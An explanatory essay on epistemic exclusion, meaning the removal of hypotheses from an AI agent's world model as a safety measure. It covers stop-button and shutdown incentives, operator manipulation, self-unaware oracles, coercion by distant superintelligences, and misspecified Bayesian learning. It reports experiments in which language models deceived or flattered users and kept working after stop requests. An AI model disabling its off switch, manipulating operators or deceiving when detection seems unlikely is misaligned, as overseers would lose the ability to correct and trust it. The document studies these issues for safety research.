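# Deliberately restricting an agent's hypothesis space as a safety measure

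## Hypotheses, priors and ways of leaving one out

Restricting an agent's hypothesis space means building a learning system so that it never considers certain accounts of the world, including some that are true. Researchers in AI safety have proposed this because a capable system may be harder to control if it knows certain things, such as how its supervisors think or how its own off switch works. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky called such a limit "epistemic exclusion" in his 2015 work *Epistemic exclusion*. The proposal departs from ordinary practice, in which designers want a learner to be able to discover whatever is true, and evaluating it requires some learning theory.

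A *hypothesis* is a candidate account of the world that gives a probability to each thing the agent might observe, usually depending on what the agent does. Take a warehouse robot with a red button on its casing. On one hypothesis the button is live, and the robot halts in mid-task 30% of the time because somebody presses it. On another the button is a dummy, and the robot halts 1% of the time through ordinary faults. The *hypothesis space* (many papers write *model class*) is the set of all hypotheses the agent is able to consider. *A Monte Carlo AIXI Approximation* (2009), which describes a practical agent of this type, sets out what its designer has to settle: a class of possible environments, a starting weight for each, and a rule for changing the weights as experience comes in. The starting weights are the *prior*, the weights after some data are the *posterior*, and the rule is Bayes'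 rule:

$$w(h \mid e) = \frac{w(h)\,h(e)}{\sum_{h'} w(h')\,h'(e)}$$

Here $w(h)$ is the weight of hypothesis $h$ before the observation $e$, and $h(e)$ is the probability that $h$ assigned to $e$. The formula multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability it assigned to what happened, then rescales the weights so that they add up to one. Suppose the robot starts with 1% on the live button and 99% on the dummy. A halt is 30 times more likely if the button is live, so one halt raises the weight on the live button to about 23%, and a second halt immediately after raises it to about 90%.

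All of this works best when the space contains the truth, in which case machine-learning theorists call the space *realizable*. *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* (2019) uses the standard definition of the opposite term: a family of models is *misspecified* if it does not contain the process that generates the data. In *Epistemic Traps*, Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026) add a practical test. A space is misspecified if, for some action, even the best available hypothesis predicts the consequences imperfectly, so misspecification can be small or large.

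Theorists mostly treat misspecification as a hazard. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) warns that it can leave a Bayesian agent with confidently wrong posteriors and unreliable decisions. Some safety proposals also require the agent's hypothesis space to include the true hypothesis. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio and colleagues (2024) derive bounds on the probability that an action causes harm that hold only if the true theory has some prior weight. A designer who removes a true hypothesis for safety loses such guarantees, at least for the part of the world it covers.

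### The robot and its stop button

Suppose finishing a task is worth 10 to the robot and not finishing it is worth 0. An operator will press the stop button with probability 0.3, but the robot can disable the button beforehand, which reduces its payoff by 1. If the robot knows that the button works, leaving it alone yields $0.7 \times 10 = 7$ on average and disabling it yields $10 - 1 = 9$, so the robot disables it. The robot doesn't need a drive for self-preservation to do this, only the goal of finishing the task.

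If the robot's hypothesis space excludes the possibility that the button works, the robot expects 10 from leaving the button alone and 9 from disabling it, so it leaves the button alone. Its goal hasn't changed, and the button still works. Three times in ten, the operator presses it and the robot stops. The robot therefore expects 10 but gets 7 on average, and the operator keeps control because of that error.

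The example is a small case of what *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) calls the shutdown problem. Soares and colleagues prove that if an agent's payoff for shutting down is below some threshold, it will give up some payoff to make a button press less likely. With this robot's numbers the threshold is about 6.7, so another repair could be to give the robot a payoff of 10 whenever it stops. Leaving the button alone is then worth 10 and disabling it 9, the same figures that exclusion produced, but all the robot's beliefs are true. The payoff has to be set carefully, because Soares and colleagues also prove that too high a payoff gives the agent a reason to get its button pressed, perhaps by behaving alarmingly.

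A third repair needs the robot to know more about the operator. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) show that a robot which sees the operator as a random process, pressing at a fixed rate, does worse by waiting for permission than by choosing for itself, except in a few cases where the two are equal. If the robot is unsure whether its task is good and takes a press as evidence that the task is bad, it gains by leaving the switch in place, provided the operator's choices are sensible enough. Reasoning this way requires a decent model of why people press buttons, so a designer who has excluded such models cannot use this repair.

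Current systems sometimes keep working after a request to stop. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted such requests into recorded work sessions and tested seven language models on them. Non-compliance rates were 0.8%, 3.6% and 1.4% in three settings, and no model complied every time.

### Five ways to keep the button out of the robot's plans

"The robot doesn't know about the button" could describe at least five designs. A designer can delete the hypothesis that the button works from the robot's hypothesis space, give it zero or very low prior weight, let the robot believe it but plan with a model that omits it, withhold the data that would support it, or tell the robot that the button doesn't work. Only deletion removes the robot's ability to represent a working button, though a prior weight of exactly zero has the same effect in practice. Withholding data and telling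 falsehoods change only what the robot has been shown. A false planning model changes neither what the robot can represent nor what it has been shown, because the robot knows the button works but doesn't use that knowledge to make decisions.

Xu and colleagues argue for deleting unsafe hypotheses, an approach they call Subjective Model Engineering. The designer makes these hypotheses impossible for the agent to represent, instead of adjusting rewards until the agent learns to avoid unsafe actions. Deletion is easy to picture when the hypotheses are in a list, but a large neural network has no such list. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that its beliefs are implicit and entangled, and they suggest splitting the system into modules so that a designer can constrain specific parts, such as the one that assesses risk.

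One way to leave out a hypothesis is to give it a prior weight of zero. Bayes' rule updates a weight by multiplying it, so a robot that starts at zero will stay there however many halts it observes. In *AIXIjs*, a thesis on idealised learning agents, Aslanides (2017) gives the standard advice against this, known as Cromwell's rule, which is to avoid assigning zero to anything that might be true. He also notes that an agent that has wrongly ruled out the truth is informally said to be in "Bayes Hell". Excluding a true hypothesis by zero weight deliberately puts an agent in that condition with respect to one fact.

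A low weight above zero has a different effect from a weight of zero, because repeated halts can raise it. Disabling the button gains the robot 3 if the button is live and loses it 1 either way, so the robot does better by disabling it once the live button has more than a third of the weight. The robot that started at 1% passes one third on its second halt in a row. If it had started at one in a million, it would pass one third on the fourth, so making the prior ten thousand times smaller delays disabling by only two halts.

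Complexity penalties are finite in this way. AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment, gives each one a prior weight of $2^{-K}$, where $K$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates it. A hypothesis that needs 20 more bits than its rival starts with about a millionth of the rival's weight, but enough evidence can still favor it. An agent that chooses its own actions, however, may never gather that evidence. Aslanides reports a theorem of Leike and Hutter on "dogmatic" priors, which shows that even when every hypothesis has some weight, a designer can choose the weights so that the agent sticks to a given policy for as long as that policy keeps earning more than some small amount. The agent then never tries the actions that might correct it. This would do little for the stop button, because the robot is halted whether or not it looks for evidence.

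**A false planning model.** Orseau and Armstrong, in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), describe a robot that earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for fetching boxes from outside. Half the time it rains, and the operator shuts the robot down and carries it in. A trip outside is therefore worth only 0.5 on average, so a robot that counts the interruptions as part of its task learns to stay indoors. Orseau and Armstrong want the robot not to learn about the interruptions, or at least to act as if none will ever happen again, however many it has been through. They treat an interruption as a temporary override of the robot's behaviour rather than as part of the environment. Some standard learning algorithms then need no changes. Q-learning, for example, values an action by the best move available afterwards, even if the robot was forced to make a different one.

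The false model needs careful wording, because two assumptions that both sound like "ignore the button" can have different effects. Suppose an intact delivery is worth 10, but one in five arrives damaged and earns nothing, so the task is worth 8 on average. Suppose also that the robot could give up 0.5 to ensure that the operator always presses the button when there is damage. A planner that assumes *the button does nothing* values this arrangement at 7.5 and ignores it. A planner that assumes *nobody will press the button* infers that there can be no damage under the arrangement, because damage would lead to a press. It therefore values the arrangement at 9.5, which gives the robot a reason to manipulate the operator.

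**Withholding data.** For the stop button, the obvious way to do this is to erase every episode in which the operator intervened and train the robot on the rest. *Removing interrupted histories doesn't debias* shows that this can make interventions more frequent. Suppose a shortcut leads half the time to a clear aisle, where the robot gets a reward of 10, and half the time to a restricted area, where the operator always stops it and it gets 0. The shortcut's average reward is 5, and another route reliably gives 7. With the stopped episodes erased, the shortcut appears to give 10 every time, so the robot takes it and the operator has to stop it more often than before. Which episodes were missing depended on where the shortcut led, and the robot had no way to correct for that.

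**Telling the agent something false.** The operator could write in the robot's manual that the button is disconnected. A robot that can consider the possibility that the button works will treat this as testimony that might be wrong, and seeing the button halt it a few times may be enough to outweigh the manual.

The experiments in *Epistemic Traps* belong here, although the theory behind them is about deletion. Xu and colleagues gave language models a choice between an honest action worth 10 and a deceptive one worth 100 if it succeeded and −100 if it was caught. Deception has the lower expected payoff once the chance of detection passes 45%. They used the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before its task, to simulate a restricted range of beliefs. Models prompted to think detection very unlikely deceived almost every time, even when detection was nearly certain, while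 those prompted to think it very likely almost never deceived, even when nobody was ever caught. The same technique therefore made models much safer or kept them deceiving, depending on which beliefs it left out. The experiments are weaker evidence that models keep believing a falsehood they are told, since each run had only 50 rounds and the models saw only the last ten results.

### What the evidence has to answer

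Three questions apply to each of these designs: is the agent safer, what does it lose, and does the exclusion last?

The robot passes one safety test by leaving its button alone, but it may fail another as a result. The philosopher Elliott Thornley asks for agents that neither prevent nor cause the pressing of their shutdown button. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) drops the second half of that requirement, on the grounds that an agent whose actions would lead to catastrophe perhaps ought to encourage its own shutdown. The robot cannot do this, because it cannot conceive of a working button. Soares and colleagues object more generally to designs that block the expression of an agent's motives without changing them, because a clever enough agent may find a way round the block. Exclusion removes the reason to resist only while the hypothesis stays excluded. The robot's goal never changed,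 so if it again considers that the button might work, it regains the full incentive to disable the button.

Leaving out a hypothesis can lose an agent reward. In one of Orseau and Armstrong's examples, an agent that disregards interruptions sticks to a course that yields a reward of 2 if nobody interferes but less than 1.75 if it is interrupted at least half the time, when an alternative would have yielded a steady 1.8. That loss is intended, but there are also unintended losses, which are harder to bound because facts are connected. Yudkowsky asks how an AI could be very good at predicting everything except the contents of your basement, or how a good mathematician could never find out whether 333 is prime. The mathematician would have to avoid adding up the digits or multiplying 3 by 111. Similarly, a robot that disregards interruptions could not plan to put down a fragile load before a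 likely halt.

The exclusion may not last, because the robot still halts three times in ten and will favour whichever permitted hypothesis best predicts that. One candidate is "My motor cuts out when the operator reaches for my casing", which doesn't mention the button. It is a *substitute hypothesis* because it makes nearly the same predictions as the excluded one, and a robot that believed it would have good reason to keep the operator's hands away. Yudkowsky expects many naive exclusions to fail this way, with the AI building something that is technically not a model of the basement but works like one. He allows that an exclusion with a practical purpose might only need to be good enough for that purpose.

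## Which hypotheses people have proposed to exclude, and why

In 2015, Yudkowsky defined epistemic exclusion as giving an AI either no model of some part of reality or only crude models of it, from a restricted class that rules out the best possible predictions. He also considered whether the limit would be "reflectively stable", meaning that an AI able to examine and rewrite itself would choose to keep it. He wrote that nobody had yet investigated how to build in such a limit. The main proposals would exclude hypotheses about human minds, the AI itself, and distant superintelligences. These hypotheses are true or might be, and the worry is what an AI would do if it believed them.

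In the comments on his essay *Bridge Collapse*, Bensinger (2014) gave a different reason for restricting an AI's hypotheses. People have to check the prior before the AI runs, and they can only check a simple one. AIXI's complexity penalty is a uniform rule that people can analyse in advance, but it covers only hypotheses that a computer can simulate. Covering others would require new rules, and a small mistake in those could give too much weight to a hypothesis like "the irreducible witch down the street did it". Bensinger did not want to exclude hypotheses for being silly, because he expected a well-designed AI to give those low probability by itself.

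A commenter called glomerulus replied that an AI can recover from giving a hypothesis too much weight, but not from giving it zero weight. Glomerulus gave the example of an AI that starts out 99% sure the sky is orange and soon finds out otherwise. This is right for an AI that sees plenty of relevant data, but less reassuring for an agent with a dogmatic prior. Bensinger's kind of exclusion has smaller drawbacks than the others as long as the hypotheses he leaves out are false, because the data will then rarely favour them.

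### Human minds

The most ambitious proposal to exclude human minds is the "behaviorist genie". *Behaviorist genie*, an article on the AI alignment wiki Arbital, describes it in detail. A genie here is an AI that carries out limited tasks for a user, and a behaviorist genie can model minds only in ways on an approved list. The name alludes to the psychologists, such as B. F. Skinner, who avoided talking about what goes on inside people's heads. The genie could still understand materials and machines extremely well, and Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* suggests that it might invent and deploy nanotechnology.

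Two of the design's five aims concern "mindcrime", the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for mistreating a computation that has moral standing. An AI that predicts people by simulating them in enough detail might create conscious beings and then delete them, and so might processes it runs for other purposes. The other three aims are to stop the AI from manipulating its programmers, stop it from modelling distant superintelligences, and make self-improvement somewhat harder.

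Nobody has most of the tools these restrictions would require. Preventing mindcrime requires a test that certifies that a computation is not a person. The test has to cover every hypothesis the AI might consider and leave no loopholes, while still passing enough computations for the AI to function. Restricting models of humans requires a reliable way to detect when the AI starts modelling one, even when it is modelling something that people only partly affect, such as traffic or the price of copper.

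Arbital also discusses an AI that runs a known algorithm and doesn't improve itself. Human monitors would approve each new subject it could think about, and would never approve the manipulation of programmers. This avoids the need for a general test but could require a lot of monitoring. If the AI tried to open a new topic involving human behaviour once a second, the monitors would have to review 86,400 requests a day.

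The alignment researcher Paul Christiano objected in a comment that he would be shocked if people gave up so much usefulness for safety. He thought this would happen only if every reasonable approach to controlling AI had failed, and only in a world that was very well coordinated or had been taken over by a group that was. He also doubted that the restriction would make control much easier. The robot with the stop button is safe only until it starts thinking about people, and Christiano argued that any such AI has something deeply wrong with it that will probably cause trouble in some other way.

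One possible reply is that exclusion can be one precaution among many. Yudkowsky later announced, in *Let’s See You Write That Corrigibility Tag*, that he was writing a list of safety principles for a work of fiction, and *corrigibility at some small length by dath ilan* reproduces that list. "Behaviorism" is one of its more than a dozen entries, and the rationale for it covers all minds, human or not. An accurate model of a mind that would attack its operators has to reproduce that mind's reasoning, some of which might leak out of the part of the system meant to contain it. The list includes other principles that should still work if behaviorism fails. Christiano's objection still applies, however, because a backup that cripples the AI does so even if it is never needed.

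The same list contains a milder principle, "Domaining", under which the AI learns only what its task requires and tries to keep different subjects separate. For instance, it may have a simple model of its operators, but it should not use that model while working out how to build a molecular tool. Domaining is more like planning with a model that omits the button than like deleting a hypothesis, and it would probably reduce capability less.

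In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant made a more practical case for excluding models of humans. In their example, an AI designs a transit system for a new city, and experts think the plan looks good. Suppose half of the AI's plans are good, and the experts approve 90% of good plans and 10% of bad ones. Their approval then raises the probability that a plan is good from 50% to 90%. But if the AI has learned what the experts like and submits only plans they will approve, the probability stays at 50%. If the AI knows about transit but nothing about the experts, they can audit its plans independently.

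Excluding human models doesn't completely prevent an AI from producing bad plans that look good to people. If the experts reject a plan, the designers will adjust the AI and try again, and enough rounds of this will favour versions that produce such plans by accident. Kumar and Garrabrant expect this pressure to be much weaker than the pressure inside an AI that is actively working out what people will approve.

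Their other arguments mostly concern what happens if something goes wrong. If a programming error reverses the AI's objective, the result is likely to be worse when the objective was human welfare than when it was solving puzzles. An AI that accurately represents what people value also gives outsiders something to threaten. Kumar and Garrabrant add that, because humans are agents, predicting their choices may produce agent-like subsystems with their own goals, although they think the extra risk is small.

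They also list reasons why human models are hard to avoid. A transit system is for people, so even describing the task of designing one conveys information about them, and a puzzle contains information about whoever set it. It is also not obvious how a brilliant theorem prover that knows nothing of human values would lead to a good future. They suggested, among other things, favouring AI trained in artificially generated virtual worlds over AI trained on human text and video. Developers have since mostly done the opposite, and the leading language models learn from enormous quantities of human writing.

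Garrabrant's reasons had changed by the time he debated the question with Rohin Shah of DeepMind, in a conversation that Bensinger (2021) published as *Garrabrant and Shah on human modeling in AGI*. He was now mainly concerned with whether people could tell what an AI was thinking about. He said that with perhaps twenty years of serious work, they might learn to distinguish an AI thinking about physics from one thinking about humans, but he had no hope that they could distinguish an AI that models people to help them from one that models people to manipulate them. Inspectors would at least be able to check whether an AI was obeying a ban on all thinking about people.

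Shah's main reply was that the ban also rules out a valuable form of oversight, in which human supervisors judge how an AI reached its answers as well as the answers themselves. Feedback on reasoning teaches the AI a lot about humans, because people have no human-independent way of saying what good reasoning looks like. An AI that must stay ignorant of people can therefore get feedback only on its results, and it might get good results by a process that nobody would endorse. Garrabrant agreed that this was a real risk, but he thought it was different in kind from the risk of manipulation and wasn't confident which was larger.

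The ban's drawbacks depend on the kind of work. Shah guessed, using a number he admitted to making up, that feedback on reasoning might increase the human information in a physics system tenfold, but in a marketing system by only about 1%. This is a problem for the proposal because physics is where excluding human models looks most feasible, and also where supervising the AI's reasoning would most undermine the exclusion.

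Shah thought an AI ignorant of people might be fairly safe if it was only somewhat smarter than humans, because betraying people successfully requires knowing about them. He worried much more about far more capable systems. If such an AI wanted resources, it would have a reason to study the outside world, and might quickly learn about humans and act against them. An audience member added that an AI that understands agents in general might attack whoever is running it without knowing they are human. Garrabrant called thinking about agents "already scary", though less so than thinking about humans. Shah said a designer taking this route would probably also want to make the much bigger exclusion of agency in general. Garrabrant was unsure whether any very powerful system could do without it.

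They disagreed more about the alternatives than about human models. Shah was fairly optimistic that oversight would work, and considered the usual approach of using human feedback over a hundred times more likely to succeed than avoiding human models. Garrabrant thought every available plan was likely to fail, so he wanted researchers to look into avoiding human models as well, even though he gave it only a small chance of being enough to "save the world".

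### The AI itself

Several people commenting on *Bridge Collapse* wondered whether an AI that couldn't think about its own hardware might be easier to control. The essay is about agents that assume the world can affect them only through their sensors. Such an agent might not worry about an anvil falling on it, because "my hardware is smashed and I stop computing" is not among its hypotheses. One commenter, Adele_L, suggested that this blind spot could work like a fuse, because an over-ambitious AI looking for more computing power might reprogram the nearest computer, its own, and destroy itself. Another, jsalvatier, thought an AI would be easier to confine if it could not see why confinement mattered to it.

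Bensinger replied that he worried most that such agents would never become generally intelligent. Careful designers might waste years on them while a less careful group built something that worked. He also didn't trust himself to predict their mistakes. For example, an agent that wanted paperclips might tamper with its own camera and believe it had filled the world with paperclips.

These agents are wrong about what they are made of, but they still represent themselves as acting. In *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle*, Steven Byrnes (2019) proposed removing the idea of "me" altogether. His oracle learns to predict data, perhaps the entire internet, and its world model does not mark the oracle, its parts or its effects as special. For example, if the oracle runs on a supercomputer in Mexico, its world model may include that machine and its AI project, learned from news stories, but does not identify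 them as the oracle itself.

People can't question a system like this in the usual way, because it has no concept of being addressed. Byrnes suggests using a separate, unintelligent program to search the oracle's model and write out the result. To find a cure for cancer, the program would look for the most probable scenario in which somebody discovers one within ten years. The scenario might describe scientists combining two existing therapies, and people could then test the combination.

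Asking the oracle again later is harder. By then the newspapers may be full of stories about the oracle in Mexico that cured cancer, and the least unlikely way for anyone to find a cure for Alzheimer's disease may be for the scientists there to ask their oracle. The oracle would then have to predict its own answer, which it can do only roughly, because a perfect prediction would require simulating itself. Byrnes thought it very unlikely that the oracle would mistakenly predict a manipulative answer, but as a precaution he would still ask for a scenario in which the discoverers have no access to any AI oracle.

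Byrnes argued that an oracle with no idea that its output affects anything would have no reason to deceive people or preserve itself. It could still give a harmful answer by accident, such as describing a treatment without mentioning that it starts a plague. He proposed to handle this by asking follow-up questions and rejecting very improbable scenarios. He accepted that the oracle would need people to act on its answers, and that the design seemed incompatible with reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from the consequences of its own actions.

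In the comments, Shah agreed that an oracle like this would probably be safe, or at least that self-unawareness would probably fix the problems that come from agency. But he objected that nobody knows how to build one. Knowing that you affect the world often helps you predict it, so a system trained to predict well may learn that it affects the world. He expected this to happen with two of Byrnes's three examples, a future descendant of the language model GPT-2 and an algorithm modelled on the human neocortex.

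Byrnes's remaining example was a hypothetical computer of unlimited power running Solomonoff induction, an idealised prediction method that weights programs by their length, as AIXI does. He first wrote that such a computer would never arrive at the thought "I am a hypercomputer running Solomonoff Induction", but later added a correction saying that the computer only selects a program, which then makes the predictions. He called it "not so obvious" whether the selected program has a concept of itself.

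The correction weakens the whole proposal, because neural networks come about in a similar way. Byrnes explained in the comments that researchers understand the procedure that trains a model like GPT-2 much better than they understand the model it produces. The trained model may therefore have a concept of itself even though the training procedure has none.

One way to keep the oracle ignorant is to remove all traces of its influence from its data. A commenter who favoured this in principle doubted that it would work, because a company he had once worked for anonymised customer records to the European legal standard and later found that it could still narrow each record down to about three people. Byrnes preferred to leave the data alone and prevent the oracle from recording facts about its own computation, such as "I wrote 0 to this register". The oracle might then see that somebody had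 read a 0 and acted on it, but would not connect this with its own actions. He compared the task to computer security and admitted that a timing fault in the code could let information through. Other commenters thought the separation could never be complete, since any program is also a physical process. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of problems in the theory of agents, likewise treats an agent as a physical part of the world it reasons about.

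Another objection was that a process can behave as if it wanted to survive without any self-knowledge. Evolution has none, yet it has produced organisms that preserve themselves. If many groups run oracles and tend to keep the ones whose answers encourage further use, the remaining oracles may give answers that promote their own continued use, even without self-knowledge. Byrnes replied that this danger is slower and more manageable than an AI that plans for its survival from the start. That seems right, but it means that self-unawareness addresses only planning, not this kind of selection.

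Later in 2019, in a discussion of whether systems built only to predict could be dangerous, Byrnes considered whether an AI could know that it exists without understanding how it thinks. He didn't expect that state to last, because an AI that is good at finding patterns should notice that its own thinking resembles people's, much as physicists noticed that planets and apples fall in the same way. He concluded that the only reliable way to prevent deep self-understanding is to prevent even the most basic self-awareness. The person he was debating replied that most animals don't seem introspective, and that machine-learning systems had surpassed humans at some tasks without, as far as he knew, becoming introspective by themselves. Skill at prediction and self-understanding might therefore be largely separate abilities, which would make self-understanding easier to exclude. Excluding it would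 perhaps also be less necessary, because he suspected that the danger came more from acting like an agent than from self-awareness.

### Superintelligences elsewhere in the universe

One proposal is that an AI should not think about superintelligences in other parts of the universe. Arbital's *Distant superintelligences can coerce the most probable environment of your AI* explains how such thinking could let one of them manipulate the AI. Suppose that an AI cares about what its programmers want and treats them as the most likely cause of the keystrokes it receives. A distant superintelligence could simulate many AIs with the same experiences. If the AI cannot tell whether it is the original or one of the copies, and considers itself equally likely to be any of them, 99,999 copies would make it 99.999% sure that it is in a simulation. The most likely cause of its keystrokes would then be the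 superintelligence, which could give the simulated programmers any wishes it chose.

No signal has to reach Earth for this to work. The damage comes from the local AI's beliefs about what the superintelligence would do, and the superintelligence might run the copies because it expects an AI to reason this way. It would gain influence over everything the AI went on to control, and the simulations would take fairly few resources.

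Arbital gives three conditions under which the attack should succeed. The AI has to reason about the physical causes of its experiences. It has to believe that there are distant superintelligences that would reason this way and care about what happens here. And its goals have to depend on its beliefs about its surroundings, so that changing those beliefs changes what it does.

Excluding distant superintelligences removes the second condition, and Arbital recommends this for any AI that is not meant to run the world by itself. It should hardly affect the rest of the AI's model, since astronomers have found no aliens. Excluding human minds would affect the model much more, because people influence almost everything an AI might study on Earth. An oracle like Byrnes's might block the attack in a different way, since a system with no concept of itself would not reason about which of the copies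 it is.

Christiano, who had described this kind of attack earlier, was doubtful about the exclusion. If humans can think of such scenarios, he wrote, it seems "pretty futile" to try to stop a sophisticated AI from considering them. He preferred to make the AI less easily persuaded, since a good learner should stop predicting that it is in a simulation after being wrong a hundred times. Yudkowsky replied that the belief might not be an error. Simulating an early AI would take a superintelligence very little computing power, so such simulations might really exist, and a method that removes only false beliefs would then leave this one in place. Christiano's answer also seems to work only if the simulations differ from reality before the decision that matters. Otherwise the AI has no past mistakes to learn from.

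The same difficulty appears in Christiano's related argument that the universal prior, the starting set of weights in Solomonoff induction, is "malign". Mark Xu sets out the core of the argument in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*. Very short programs can simulate universes (the rules of Conway's Game of Life, a simple grid simulation, fit in a few lines), and intelligent beings may evolve in some of them. Those beings might work out that someone elsewhere is using the prior to make important decisions, and then arrange for their universe's output to influence the predictions.

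*Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* gives an example of how this could matter. A person will spend a year in a sealed room thinking about a question, and other people use a predictor to get the answer immediately. One program that fits all the data so far simulates our world, including the room. Another simulates a universe whose inhabitants copy our data accurately until the question arrives and then give an answer that suits them. Both programs have predicted everything correctly, so their relative weight depends only on their lengths. If the second is 10 bits shorter, it has about a thousand times the weight, and the predictor will almost certainly give the inhabitants' answer.

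No real computer can run Solomonoff induction, and *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* points out that this is a problem for the attackers too. Beings inside a computable program cannot calculate the universal prior or simulate anyone who is using it, so it is unclear what it would mean for them to search for its users. A commenter on *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* suggests considering a cut-off version that includes only programs up to some length and running time. This version keeps the main guarantee that its total prediction error, measured in bits, exceeds that of any efficient predictor within those limits by at most the length of that predictor's shortest description. Computable beings could reason about such a version, so the objection is much weaker against it. But a program that has to simulate billions of years of evolution may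 exceed the time limit, so the danger depends partly on where the designer sets that limit.

Excluding these hypotheses would be harder than telling an AI to avoid the subject of aliens, because they are programs that could explain ordinary data, and nothing labels them as being about minds. A designer would have to recognise which programs contain intelligent beings. That is close to the test for persons that the behaviorist genie needs, and nobody has such a test.

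Excluding the self might even make this problem worse. *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* attributes part of the weakness to the fact that Solomonoff induction does not expect to be "running on a computer". Anything that makes predictions about our universe is also part of it, but the universal prior gives no extra weight to worlds that contain the predictor. The essay expresses many reservations about the argument but gives it some credence because of this omission. An oracle that cannot conceive of itself as a machine in the world might have the same weakness, because it could not use its own existence as evidence against a program that simulates some other universe.

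## What Bayesian learning does when the truth is missing

An agent whose hypothesis space lacks the truth still has to divide its weight among the hypotheses it has. Statisticians work out where the weight will go using the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, which measures how badly one probability distribution predicts data drawn from another. If $p(y)$ is the true probability of an observation $y$ and $h(y)$ is the probability that a hypothesis gives it, the divergence is

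$$D(p \,\|\, h) = \sum_y p(y)\,\ln\frac{p(y)}{h(y)}$$

The divergence is zero if the hypothesis matches the truth and positive otherwise. It is measured in nats. If one hypothesis's divergence is one nat higher than another's, its probability relative to the other typically falls by a factor of about 2.7 with each observation.

### The closest permitted hypothesis wins

Suppose a coin is fair, but the agent allows only two hypotheses, that it lands heads 20% of the time or that it does so 60% of the time. The divergence is 0.223 nats for the first and 0.020 for the second. Each head triples the odds in favour of 60% and each tail halves them, so a head and a tail together multiply the odds by 1.5. After 100 tosses with 50 heads, the odds have been multiplied by $1.5^{50}$, or about 640 million. Even an agent that started out 99.9% sure of the 20% hypothesis would now favour the other by more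 than 600,000 to one.

The agent is practically certain of something false. Bayes' rule only compares the permitted hypotheses with each other, so extreme confidence in one of them doesn't show whether it fits the data well or badly. The same 100 tosses favour a fair coin, which the agent can't consider, over the 60% hypothesis by only about 8 to one. After 1,000 tosses the ratio would be over 700 million to one, so the error is hard to notice at first but becomes obvious to anyone who can consider a fair coin.

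*Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* (Berk, 1966) proved the general result that, under certain conditions, the posterior ends up confined to the permitted hypotheses with the smallest KL divergence from the truth. *Non-Bayesian Learning in Misspecified Models* (Bervoets, Faure and Renou, 2024) sets out a simple version. The agent has finitely many hypotheses, each with nonzero prior weight, and there are finitely many possible observations. Each observation is drawn independently from the same fixed process, and every hypothesis assigns nonzero probability to anything that can happen. The last condition matters when a designer excludes hypotheses, because if the agent observes something to which all the remaining hypotheses assigned zero probability, Bayes' rule divides by zero and leaves the posterior undefined.

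The result holds because the log odds between two hypotheses are a running total, and each observation adds a small amount to it. By the law of large numbers, the average amount added approaches the difference between the two divergences. The total therefore grows in proportion to the amount of data, while the prior contributes only a fixed starting amount.

Berk also showed that the posterior need not settle if several hypotheses are equally close to the truth. Suppose the agent with the fair coin allows only 40% and 60% as the chance of heads. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of 60% by 1.5 and each tail divides them by 1.5, so the odds wander at random. The agent will become almost certain of one hypothesis, later of the other, and will keep switching however long it watches.

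For a designer, the theorem means that excluding a hypothesis hands its weight to whatever fits next best. Take the robot that halts 30% of the time because an operator presses its stop button. If the remaining hypotheses are ordinary faults, which predict halts 1% of the time, and a worn motor, which predicts them 20% of the time, then 20 tasks with six halts favour the motor by about 3 million to one. The robot leaves the button alone, as intended, but it also has good reason to ask for a new motor. (A substitute hypothesis that predicted the halts better would beat both.)

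### When the agent's actions change its data

Berk's learner only observes, whereas an agent that acts on its beliefs also affects the data it sees next, which may support or undermine those beliefs. Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, define an equilibrium for such an agent. In equilibrium, the agent acts optimally given its beliefs, and it assigns probability only to the permitted hypotheses that best fit the data its behaviour produces. They prove that at least one equilibrium always exists in the finite problems they study, and that if the agent's behaviour converges, which it may not, it converges to an equilibrium.

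In one example, a monopolist can charge 2 or 10 for a product. Average sales are 42 minus 4 times the price, which gives 34 at the low price and 2 at the high price. Average revenue is 68 or 20, so the monopolist should always charge 2. The monopolist correctly believes that demand is a straight line, but considers only lines that start between 33 and 40 at a price of zero and fall by 3 to 3.5 for each unit of price.

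If the monopolist charges 2 for a long time, the only permitted line that fits the sales is 40 minus 3 times the price. This line predicts sales of 10 at a price of 10, and so revenue of 100, which makes the high price look better. But a monopolist who always charged 10 would sell 2 units on average, and every permitted line that fits those sales predicts revenue of more than 53 at the low price, so the low price would look better. Nyarko (1991), in *Learning in mis-specified models and the possibility of cycles*, had already studied a special case of this problem and found that the monopolist never settles on one price.

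The only equilibrium is mixed, with the monopolist charging the low price 35 times out of 36. The best-fitting demand line is then 40 minus 3⅓ times the price, which predicts revenue of 66.7 at either price, so the monopolist has no reason to prefer one. Actual revenue also averages 66.7, so the missing hypothesis loses the monopolist only 2% of the best possible revenue. But an agent that never settles on one action could be hard to test, because a long run of good behaviour would not show that the bad behaviour had stopped.

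Xu and colleagues apply this theory to sycophancy, in which a language model agrees with users who are wrong. The agent in their simplified model can't estimate approval of honesty and flattery separately. If it estimates that users approve of flattery with probability $\theta$, it must estimate that they approve of honesty with probability $1 - \theta$. Suppose that users approve of honest answers 80% of the time and flattering ones 60% of the time. An agent that begins by flattering sees 60% approval, infers that honesty would get only 40%, and keeps flattering. An agent that begins honestly sees 80% approval and stays honest. If the true rates are instead 40% for honesty and 30% for flattery, the agent always infers that the other kind of answer would do better, so it alternates. Xu and colleagues prove that honesty is the only behaviour that can last if users approve of it more than half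 the time and of flattery less than half the time. For an agent with the full hypothesis space, it would be enough for users to approve of honesty more often than flattery.

They tested language models from six families for these patterns, using 100 combinations of approval rates and 50 rounds for each. The models were reliably honest roughly where the theory predicts, and they switched most often when both approval rates were low. This is suggestive, but a model that simply repeated whatever had just worked and changed whatever had just failed would behave in much the same way, so the experiment doesn't show that the models have this particular blind spot.

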